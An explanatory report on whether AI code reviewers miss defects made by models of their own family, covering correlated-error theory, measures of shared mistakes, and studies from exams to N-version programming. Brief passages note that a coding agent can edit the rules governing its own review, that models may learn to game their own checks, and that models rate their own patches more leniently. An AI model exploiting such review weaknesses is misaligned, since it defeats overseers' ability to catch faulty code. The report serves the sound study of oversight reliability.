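# Does an AI Code Reviewer Catch Mistakes Made by Its Own Model Family?

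## What an AI reviewer checks and what it can share with the author

In AI code review, a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, inspects a proposed change to a program. Software teams began using AI reviewers at about the same time as coding agents, which use a language model to plan a change, edit the files and run the tests with little human help. The two are now used together, with an agent writing a change and an AI reviewer reading it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) that this practice grew steeply on the code-hosting site GitHub during 2025.

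Review between people works because a second person may notice what the first one missed. When AI both writes and reviews a change, the reviewer may be a copy of the writer. The author model is the language model that wrote the change, and the reviewer model is the one that inspects it. Both may come from the same model family, a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model. A blind spot is a kind of defect that the reviewer model regularly fails to find. If the author model tends to produce that defect, the review adds little, even if it looks careful.

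### From coding agent to merge

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an export page that keeps timing out. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's main code. The pull request shows the diff, a line-by-line record of what would change, next to a space for discussion. If the project accepts the proposal, someone merges the edits into the main code. When GitHub launched the pull request in 2008, the merge button stayed locked until at least one other developer had approved, according to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*.

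The AI review happens after a pull request is opened and before it is merged. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviews a pull request when someone assigns it, and project owners can also set it to start automatically, either once or after every new batch of edits. It reads the rest of the project as well as the diff. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a reviewer called *Code Review* that uses several agents to search the change in parallel, each for a different class of problem. A later step checks the possible problems they find against how the code behaves. The service then ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines.

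An AI review usually produces comments of this sort. Copilot labels each one high, medium or low and often attaches replacement code that a person can accept with a click.

Some reviewers also decide whether to approve a change. Copilot's review does not count as an approval by default, but GitHub now offers a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval satisfy a project's rules as a colleague's would. A project that requires one approval can then merge a change that no second person has read. Anthropic's reviewer never approves or blocks changes, and *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call". When a developer asks Copilot for a pull request, GitHub does not count that developer's approval towards the required number.

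A review can also produce rewritten code. Anthropic's command for reviewing code on a developer's own machine has an option to apply the fixes directly, and Copilot's reviewer can pass a comment to Copilot's coding agent to implement. In the *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* experiment (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer model receives a programming problem and a draft solution and, instead of writing comments, must return a complete program, which may be the draft unchanged.

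Some researchers score a reviewer's comments to see whether it pointed to the right fault, while others run the rewritten program to see whether the fault is gone. A score from one kind of study can't be converted into a score from the other, because a reviewer can find a bug but repair it badly, or remove one by accident while rewriting the function around it.

### Recall, false alarms and regressions

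Suppose a pull request has four real defects and the reviewer posts five comments. Three comments identify real defects, and two are false alarms about code that works. The review's recall, the share of real defects that it finds, is three out of four, or 75%. Its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is three out of five, or 60%. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to know about the defects that the reviewer missed. Many experimenters therefore use planted defects, errors that they insert on purpose.

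Results are counted differently for a reviewer that rewrites code. If a reviewer receives seven programs that work and three that fail, then repairs two of the failing ones and breaks one of the working ones, Xiang and colleagues would record two fixes and one regression. A regression is a case where the reviewer's edit breaks working code. Counting only the working programs would show an increase from seven to eight, but not that the reviewer broke one.

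Vendors do not try to maximise recall. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's researchers give the value of showing a developer a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

In an invented example, a real defect would take an hour to deal with later, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty in distraction and lost trust. Posting a finding that is 50% likely to be right then saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. At 30%, the result is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so it should not. When a commercial reviewer doesn't report a defect, an outside observer therefore can't tell whether the model failed to detect it or flagged it internally and dropped it as too doubtful.

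### What author and reviewer may have in common

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to text. A model that writes code in one call and reviews it in another uses the same weights both times. One example is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose generator and reviewer Trębacz and colleagues describe as "the same underlying model with different tasks". Suppose the weights encode a factual error, such as that a certain library function returns times in UTC when it actually returns local time. The model writes code on that assumption. When it later reviews that code, it judges the mistaken line correct because its weights encode the same error.

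Models with different weights can still share blind spots because of their training data and methods. Many public code examples paste user input directly into a database query, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Two models that learned from those examples may both treat the pattern as normal. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, makes a version of this argument in *Why AI Self-Review Fails* and adds that such blind spots persist across vendors as well as across versions of one model. If Qodo is right, switching vendors removes less of the problem than one might hope.

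The conversation is the easiest of the four to separate. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so beyond its weights it has only the text in its context window. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that during a coding session the window holds every message, every file the model has read and the output of every command. A review in the same conversation therefore starts with the author's account of the problem. *Models should verify each other*, a UT Austin lecture, gives the example of a user who reports that stored data leaks between customers and tells the agent to fix the key under which the program stores it. The agent edits the key, adds a test, watches it pass and declares the fix correct. If the leak had a second cause, nothing in that conversation would prompt anyone to look for it.

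Fresh-session review takes place in a new conversation that does not contain the one in which the model wrote the code, so the reviewer no longer has that account. Some of it can still reach the reviewer through the pull request's description or the author model's code comments.

That leaves the specification, which states what the code should do. For example, an instruction might be "close accounts after 90 days of inactivity". The author model might interpret inactivity as not logging in, when the business meant not buying anything. A reviewer model that interprets the instruction the same way will compare the code with the wrong rule and find that it matches. A model from another company or a person could easily make the same mistake.

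Many projects also keep a file of standing rules, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that both coding agents and reviewers read. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer takes these rules from the version of the project that contains the proposed change, so a coding agent that edits the rules also edits the instructions for its own review.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, withholds the specification from its AI reviewer, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises a post by the company. The reviewer has to reason backwards from the code, so it can question an insecure design that the user asked for. However, a reviewer without the specification has little chance of noticing when a sound program solves the wrong problem.

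The usual arrangements separate author and reviewer to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Weights | Training data and methods | Conversation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | same | same | same | same |
| Same model, fresh session | same | same | separate | usually the same |
| Another model of the family, fresh session | different | largely the same | separate | usually the same |
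| Model from another developer, fresh session | different | partly overlapping | separate | usually the same |

In adversarial review, the reviewer model is told to assume that the change is faulty and to look for the fault. This has no row of its own because it changes the reviewer's task and can be combined with any of these arrangements.

### Products, vendors, families and models

The product name on a review does not identify the model that wrote it. Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Greptile each combine one or more language models with software that fetches files, writes prompts and formats the results. The company that sells the product may not have developed the model it uses.

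Products sold under different labels can run on models from the same family. Greptile sells a reviewer and refuses on principle to sell a coding agent, but its reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.5 when Anthropic published *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK*, an undated customer story. A team that used Greptile at that time to review code written with Claude Code was using products from two companies but the same model family, and possibly the same model.

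GitHub's *Pick a model for @copilot in pull request comments* (2026) describes an option for users to choose which of several models will make a change. The Copilot reviewer, however, uses a mix of models that users cannot switch. When Copilot reviews its own code, the reviewing model may therefore be the one that wrote the code or a different one.

Research based on public records has the same ambiguity. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb sort reviews by product, so a change written by Google's agent Jules and reviewed by Google's Gemini Code Assist counts as cross-product. They warn that their categories may not match the boundaries between companies or between underlying models. In this report, cross-vendor review means that the reviewer model and the author model come from different developers, regardless of who sells the products built on them.

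### The case against self-review and the case for it

In *AI Code Review*, Greptile co-founder Daksh Gupta (2025) called it "silly" to have Claude Sonnet write code and then expect Claude Sonnet to find the bugs, but he also gave three replies to his own objection. The first is that each call to a model starts fresh. The second is that the software around the model differs so much between a coding agent and a reviewer that they resemble two different cars with the same engine. The third is that two human colleagues are not so independent either, since they have the same kind of brain, similar training and the same employer.

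He later argued for keeping the reviewer separate from the coding agent. Gupta (2025), in *Software Needs An Independent Auditor*, compares a company that sells both to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it. He argues that one company's products tend to have similar prompts and ways of retrieving code, and therefore to make similar mistakes, and that the company has a reason to review its own agent's work leniently. In January 2026, Gupta (2026), in *There is an AI Code Review Bubble*, expected AI reviewers to approve and merge much of companies' code, which in his view makes it absurd for the agent that wrote a change to approve it.

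Qodo is blunter and calls self-review "confirmation bias at scale", arguing that a model recognises its own patterns as familiar and takes them for correct. But Qodo also says its own reviewer is independent even when it runs on the same model as the customer's coding agent, because it has a wider view of the code and a different design. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the bias comes from training, as the first claim implies, better retrieval will not remove it, though it may well help with bugs caused by not having seen the right file. Both companies sell stand-alone reviewers and define independence in a way that includes their own products, though Gupta does tell readers to allow for this commercial interest.

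Companies that sell both the model that writes code and the one that reviews it have the opposite interest, and their arguments deserve the same skepticism. Anthropic advises developers to review in a fresh context because Claude then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Cognition argues that a model has no ego to protect, and that it also works better with a short, clean context than with one that has filled up over hours of work. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI point out that a model often has to search widely among possible solutions to write a correct change, but needs only a good guess about where a change fails and a way to check in order to refute it. GitHub suggests that language models are particularly good at catching the mistakes that language models make. The extreme version of this claim is that a model is the best reviewer of its own code because it has the same habits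 as the author.

Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of mistake people have in mind. Some mistakes are slips, as when a model that handles empty lists correctly nine times out of ten gets one wrong. A second look, even by the same model, has a fair chance of catching a slip, and a fresh session probably improves the odds. Other mistakes come from something false that the model learned in training, like the time-zone error above. A fresh session doesn't help with these, because the error didn't come from the conversation. Running the code might expose the error, but rereading it probably would not. When the mistake is a misread specification, neither a fresh session nor another developer's model supplies the missing fact about what the customer wanted.

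OpenAI's researchers consider the question open. They say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but that no clean, direct measurement of this exists.

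## What independence means in probability

In probability, two events are independent if the chance that both happen equals the product of their separate chances. A reviewer from another company, or one that starts a fresh session, is independent in the everyday sense but may not be independent in this sense. Suppose an author model writes a defect in 10% of cases, and a reviewer model misses 40% of defects in tests covering every kind of case. If the author's defects and the reviewer's misses are independent, 4% of cases end with an unnoticed defect. If they aren't, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on which of the author's defects the reviewer misses.

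### The chance that a defect gets through

Let x stand for a case, meaning one task that a coding agent might receive. Write a(x) for the probability that the author model produces a defect on that case, and r(x) for the probability that the reviewer model misses the defect if it is there. The chance that both happen on case x is a(x) times r(x). With E[ ] for the average over all cases, the overall chance is

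E[a(x)r(x)] = E[a]E[r] + Cov(a, r).

We can derive this by writing each rate as its average plus its deviation from that average, multiplying the two sums, and averaging the result. Two of the four resulting terms contain a single deviation, and these vanish because deviations average to zero. The other two are the product of the averages, which is the prediction under independence, and the average product of the deviations, which is the covariance. The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss more on the cases where the author errs more.

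Take 1,000 cases, half easy and half hard. The author errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, which makes 10 easy defects and 90 hard ones. Three possible reviewers each miss 40% on average across the two kinds of case:

| Reviewer | Misses on easy cases | Misses on hard cases | Easy defects let through | Hard defects let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the author is weak | 10% | 70% | 1 | 63 | 64 |
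| Equally good everywhere | 40% | 40% | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Strong where the author is weak | 70% | 10% | 7 | 9 | 16 |

If the author's errors and the reviewer's misses were independent, we would expect 40 missed defects per 1,000 cases. The author's error rate is 8 percentage points above or below its average, and each uneven reviewer's miss rate is 30 points above or below its own average. The covariance is therefore 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 in size, or 24 defects per 1,000 cases. It is positive for one reviewer, which raises the total to 64, and negative for the other, which lowers it to 16.

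In the same example, an experimenter who planted equal numbers of defects in easy and hard cases would measure 60% recall for all three reviewers, but their recall on the author model's own defects would be 36%, 60% and 84%. Recall on planted defects is therefore a reliable estimate of recall on real ones only if the experimenter plants them where the author model tends to make mistakes.

### Why separately written programs fail together

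Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that teams who didn't communicate with each other would write programs that failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails even if the teams work in perfect isolation. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have taken the job, and write θ(x) for the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

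E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Two events can be dependent even if neither affects the other. For example, two coins might each have a 40% chance of showing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, with both coins always tossed under the same condition. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, so independence would predict two tails in 25% of tosses. In fact, both coins show tails 16% of the time under the first condition and 36% under the second, which averages to 26%.

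When failures are rare, programs can fail together far more often than they would under independence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it. Between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the other four. A random program then fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the input is almost certainly one of the difficult ones, so the other program has a 64% chance of failing too.

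For code review, this means that a reviewer with different weights, different training data and a fresh session can still miss the author's defects more often than independence predicts, because subtle defects are hard for both to detect. A correlation between their errors therefore does not by itself show that they learned the same mistakes.

Reviewing is also a different task from writing, so using one model for both does not make r(x) follow a(x) exactly. OpenAI's researchers say that refuting a change often takes less search than writing a correct one. If they are right, a model may detect some defects even in cases where it tends to produce them.

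Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that must work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

This has the same form as the formula for review. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would, as with the third reviewer in the table.

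It is much harder to show that any real pair behaves like this. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data, according to the review by Littlewood and colleagues. It was positive in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and negative in an experiment with artificially inserted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They still expected different methods to help somewhat, because two difficulty functions will rarely match exactly, and when they differ, a pair of equally reliable programs does better than Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

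That advantage depends on the programs being equally reliable. Littlewood and colleagues warn that pairing a good method with a very different but much worse one can give a worse result than using the good method twice. In code review, a fourth reviewer that missed 70% of defects in easy and hard cases alike would have no covariance with the author, but it would let through 70 defects, six more than the reviewer that shares the author's weaknesses.

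### Three causes of a missed defect

A reviewer may miss a defect because it lacks the skill to find it. It would then miss similar defects whoever wrote the code, and its average miss rate, E[r], would be high. This skill depends on more than the model's weights. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the faulty changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. The weights were the same both times, so many of the misses at low effort did not come from fixed blind spots.

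The reviewer may instead share an error with the author, as when both mistake a local time for UTC. Its misses then cluster on the cases where the author errs, which raises the covariance. People who object to self-review usually have this cause in mind.

The reviewer may instead suspect the defect but not report it, because its threshold for reporting is lenient towards the code. Commercial reviewers that drop doubtful findings are lenient by design. A lenient threshold raises the miss rate, as low skill does, but it also reduces false alarms. To test for this cause directly, Shen and colleagues had two language models read the 290 reviews that had accepted a faulty change and check whether the comments named the defect anyway. If the comments did, the reviewer had noticed the defect but given the wrong verdict.

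A better model or more effort addresses a reviewer's low skill, and a stricter instruction addresses its leniency. Only shared errors give a reason to prefer a reviewer because it comes from a different model family.

### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose a reviewer gives each change a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Three defective changes get 9, 6 and 4, and three sound ones get 7, 3 and 2. If the reviewer reports every change that scores 6 or more, it catches two of the three defects and raises one false alarm. Now suppose it becomes more lenient and scores every change two points lower. With the same cutoff, it catches only one defect and raises no false alarms. Its ability to tell defective code from sound code is the same, because it still ranks the six changes in the same order.

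AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ability to discriminate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, three defective and three sound changes form nine pairs. The defect with score 9 outranks all three sound changes, and the defects with scores 6 and 4 each outrank two. The defect therefore ranks higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78 both before and after the reviewer turned lenient.

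Many reviewers return only a verdict, with no score to rank. Researchers can then borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags and FA the share of sound changes that it flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)).

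The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is higher for a reviewer that is better at telling sound changes from defective ones. The criterion, c, is positive for a reviewer that leans towards accepting. These formulas assume that the evidence for sound and for defective changes follows bell curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that AUROC does not need this assumption.

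In the study by Shen and colleagues, three Claude models at three effort settings rejected faulty changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and sound ones in 27 of 315 (9%). These rates give a d′ of about 1.15 and a c of about 0.8, which means the reviewers could partly tell good changes from bad ones and leaned strongly towards acceptance. That fits their instructions to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The calculation is rough because it pools different models and settings. Some of the apparent misses may also have been reasonable decisions, because for 32 of the 55 faulty changes the task description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

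Comparing reviewers at their default settings can therefore mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that a judge that is worse at every possible threshold can still score higher when each judge uses its default. A threshold can also depend on who wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to others. If this raises the ratings of sound and defective patches equally, the model's AUROC on its own code stays the same, but its recall of defects at a fixed cutoff falls.

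AUROC doesn't separate low skill from shared errors, because a defect that looks right to the reviewer gets a low score in either case. Separating them requires an experiment with at least two authors and two reviewers. Suppose model A, as reviewer, finds 50% of its own defects and 70% of model B's, while B finds 60% of both sets. The difference in A's results can't be explained only by B's defects being easier to find, so at least one of the models must be relatively worse at reviewing its own code. Comparing false alarms then helps to show whether the cause is a shared error or a more lenient threshold for its own code.

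### Measures of shared errors

Few studies measure a(x) and r(x) together. Most give two models the same questions or programming tasks and compare their errors. This shows whether the models make errors on the same problems when they write answers or code. Applying the result to code review requires assuming that a model overlooks the kinds of error it makes itself. The studies also use different measures, which can give different impressions of the same data.

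One common measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure on multiple-choice questions. It leaves out questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being correct. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree one third of the time.

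That baseline can be too low. Suppose two unrelated models have the same favorite wrong option. When wrong, each model picks that option 60% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 20% of the time. When both are wrong, they will agree in 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of cases. For this reason, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles the answers in a way that preserves each model's own mix of wrong choices and uses the remaining agreement as the baseline. Even with a good baseline, the measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so two models could agree on every joint error and still make few of them.

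The chance-adjusted similarity of Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, covers all the questions. They call it CAPA and define it as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities that each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would do so. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right on 81% and choose the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more often than chance predicts,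 and a negative value means that they agree less often.

The adjustment accounts for each model's accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between questions. Two models that have nothing in common except which questions they find hard, like Eckhardt and Lee's coins, therefore get a positive score. Unequal accuracy also limits the maximum score. If one model errs on 10% of the questions and the other on 30%, they can agree on at most 80%, and the similarity can't exceed 0.44 even when the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one.

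The phi correlation needs only a list of which items each model got wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, marks each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

φ = (share both get wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The numerator is a covariance, the excess of joint errors over what independence predicts. If two models each err on 10% of items and both err on 5%, φ is 0.04 / 0.09, or 0.44. Kohli converts the average φ of a panel of k judges into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), so two judges with a φ of 0.5 are worth 1.33 votes.

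Phi is the same whether two models make the same mistake on an item or different ones. It also rises when some items are hard for both models, an effect Kohli tries to remove. Kohli groups the items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffles each judge's errors within each group. Any correlation above what remains after shuffling must come from something other than the difficulty measured by human disagreement. It could come from shared training, or from items that are hard for models but not for people.

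Studies of generated programs often compare the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number expected by chance by multiplying the two programs' failure counts and dividing by the total number of tests. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and the other fails 20, that number is two. If they both fail the same eight tests, the excess is about five standard deviations, a measure of how much the count would typically vary by chance. With 1,000 tests and the same proportions, the excess would be about 16 standard deviations, even though the programs would be no more alike. The method also treats all tests as equally hard, which can distort the result, so Nogueira and colleagues limit this by analysing ordinary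 tests and edge cases separately.

Jaccard overlap is the number of defects that both reviewers found divided by the number that at least one of them found. It depends heavily on recall. Two independent reviewers that each find 90% of the defects have an overlap of 82%, while two that each find 20% have an overlap of 11%. The overlap can thus be low just because neither reviewer finds much, which makes it the easiest of these measures to misread. People tend to take a low value as a sign that the reviewers complement each other.

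Two reviewers can have a moderate overlap in the errors they find and still be positively correlated. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one reviewer found 56 of 150 planted errors and a reviewer from another developer found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, and the Jaccard overlap was 41%. More than half of the 85 were found by only one reviewer, but independent reviewers with the same recall would have shared even fewer errors, about 24, for an overlap of 25%, and would have found 96 between them. Phi for the same data is 0.31. Counting misses instead of finds raises the overlap to 57%, because both reviewers missed the same 65 errors, where independence predicts 54.

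## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Most data on shared errors come from multiple-choice exams, where many models answer the same questions and can be checked against an answer key. Kim and colleagues analysed data from two leaderboards. The Hugging Face data include answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard include answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each.

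### Shared wrong answers on exams

When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice, and every pair of models exceeded the random rate. Part of the gap exists because almost any model is prone to choosing certain wrong options, but a few pairs matched too closely for this to fully explain their agreement. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

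They then used a regression to estimate how agreement on wrong answers changes when two models share a company or a base architecture, or are both unusually accurate:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated models of average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +7 points | +2 points |
| Same base architecture | +8 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5 points | +14 points |

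A shared company alone raises agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Models from one family often also share an architecture, so the regression predicts about 54% agreement for two average models from the same family on Hugging Face. Replacing one of them with an unrelated model would lower this to 40%, which removes about a third of the excess over random choice. The rest of the excess is unrelated to family, at least as far as company and architecture measure it.

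Most models on these leaderboards are older and weaker than current reviewers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports results for some newer models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). Their general preferences among wrong options would lead them to match only 31% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed (71%, against an expected 38%). In a third comparison, both models were wrong on only 12 questions, and the result was not statistically significant.

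These samples are tiny, but the models tended to repeat the shared wrong answers from one run to the next, so a second attempt would rarely have corrected them. Some of these answers may not reflect false beliefs, since the paper lists flawed questions as another possible cause. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error.

### Whether stronger models share more errors

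On HELM, high accuracy raises models' agreement on wrong answers far more than coming from the same company does. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using their own similarity measure, which adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so a shared base model was unlikely to produce the result. They concluded that question difficulty is not a major part of the explanation. Strong models may have only hard questions left to get wrong, but similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, so this later stage of training may make models more alike.

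Both studies date from early 2025. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer models as judges. Each judge read a prompt with two responses and picked the better one, which is closer to code review than answering an exam question is. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small models with downloadable weights, which were right 66% of the time, had an average correlation of 0.20.

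Among the strong judges, errors were about as correlated across developers as within one. The average correlation was 0.42 for judges from different developers and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. It fell to 0.07 when a strong judge was paired with a small one, but the small judge was wrong about a third of the time.

Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and the three judges otherwise erred independently, their errors would still correlate at about 0.3, because most mislabelled pairs would count as errors for all three. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little change, but they report this for the small judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. They also adjusted for difficulty, treating a pair as hard if the small judges got it wrong, and the correlation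 among strong judges was still about 0.47. This adjustment could hardly have changed the result, because the small and strong judges mostly err on different pairs.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models on ten sets of questions, using a stricter baseline than random choice. For each pair of models, the baseline uses the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how likely models are to choose the same wrong option on each question. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than this baseline predicts, with an average score of about 0.14, where zero is chance and one is the maximum. The baseline doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions, which may explain part of this score.

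The score also combines how often both models fail on the same question with how often they then give the same wrong answer. The second matters more for detecting bugs in review, because a reviewer model can detect a bug when its own answer conflicts with the code, even if that answer is also wrong. If it would have made the same mistake as the author model, there is no conflict to detect.

Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which models share fewer errors. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together and checking how much space this saved. The pairs that wrote most differently averaged a score of 0.09, about half the 0.17 of the pairs that wrote most alike. A team might therefore do better to choose a reviewer by how differently it writes than by vendor, although this result comes from question answering and may not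 hold for code.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models that fail at the same task could easily leave different bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task. It also reports that many of these bugs resemble common human errors, because the models learned from code that people wrote.

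The classic experiment on this question predates language models. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more inputs.

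The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, reports 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The students also worked from a single specification, which could have misled several of them in the same way. The blog post's author says people often raise this possibility, but knows of no published study of it.

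In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which ran 23 models between them, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 versions were then run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

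The versions resemble each other more closely than the ratio of 3.7 between these two numbers suggests. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, far more than any other, so chance overlaps with its failures make up about 85 of the expected 115. Within a single programming language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

### One geometry bug across vendors

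Nearly all of these joint failures come from one geometric mistake. Two of the program's 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle they form exceeds 90 degrees, but if one does, the circumcircle is larger.

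The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit in a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this bug would wrongly conclude that the points can't fit in a circle of radius 6.

This bug is hard to catch by running the program. The affected versions failed on 419 of the million inputs, or about one in 2,400, so each had a 92% chance of passing the 200 acceptance tests. A reviewer that relied on random tests would usually miss the bug too. To catch it reliably, the reviewer would have to read the code and know which circle the condition requires.

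Four of the five agents wrote programs that failed, while none of the 11 admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex did. Ron and colleagues compared every pair among the 21 versions that failed at least once. Of the 52 pairs from the same agent, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 (55%) of the 158 pairs from different agents. Different agents mostly used models from different vendors, though OpenCode ran both Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

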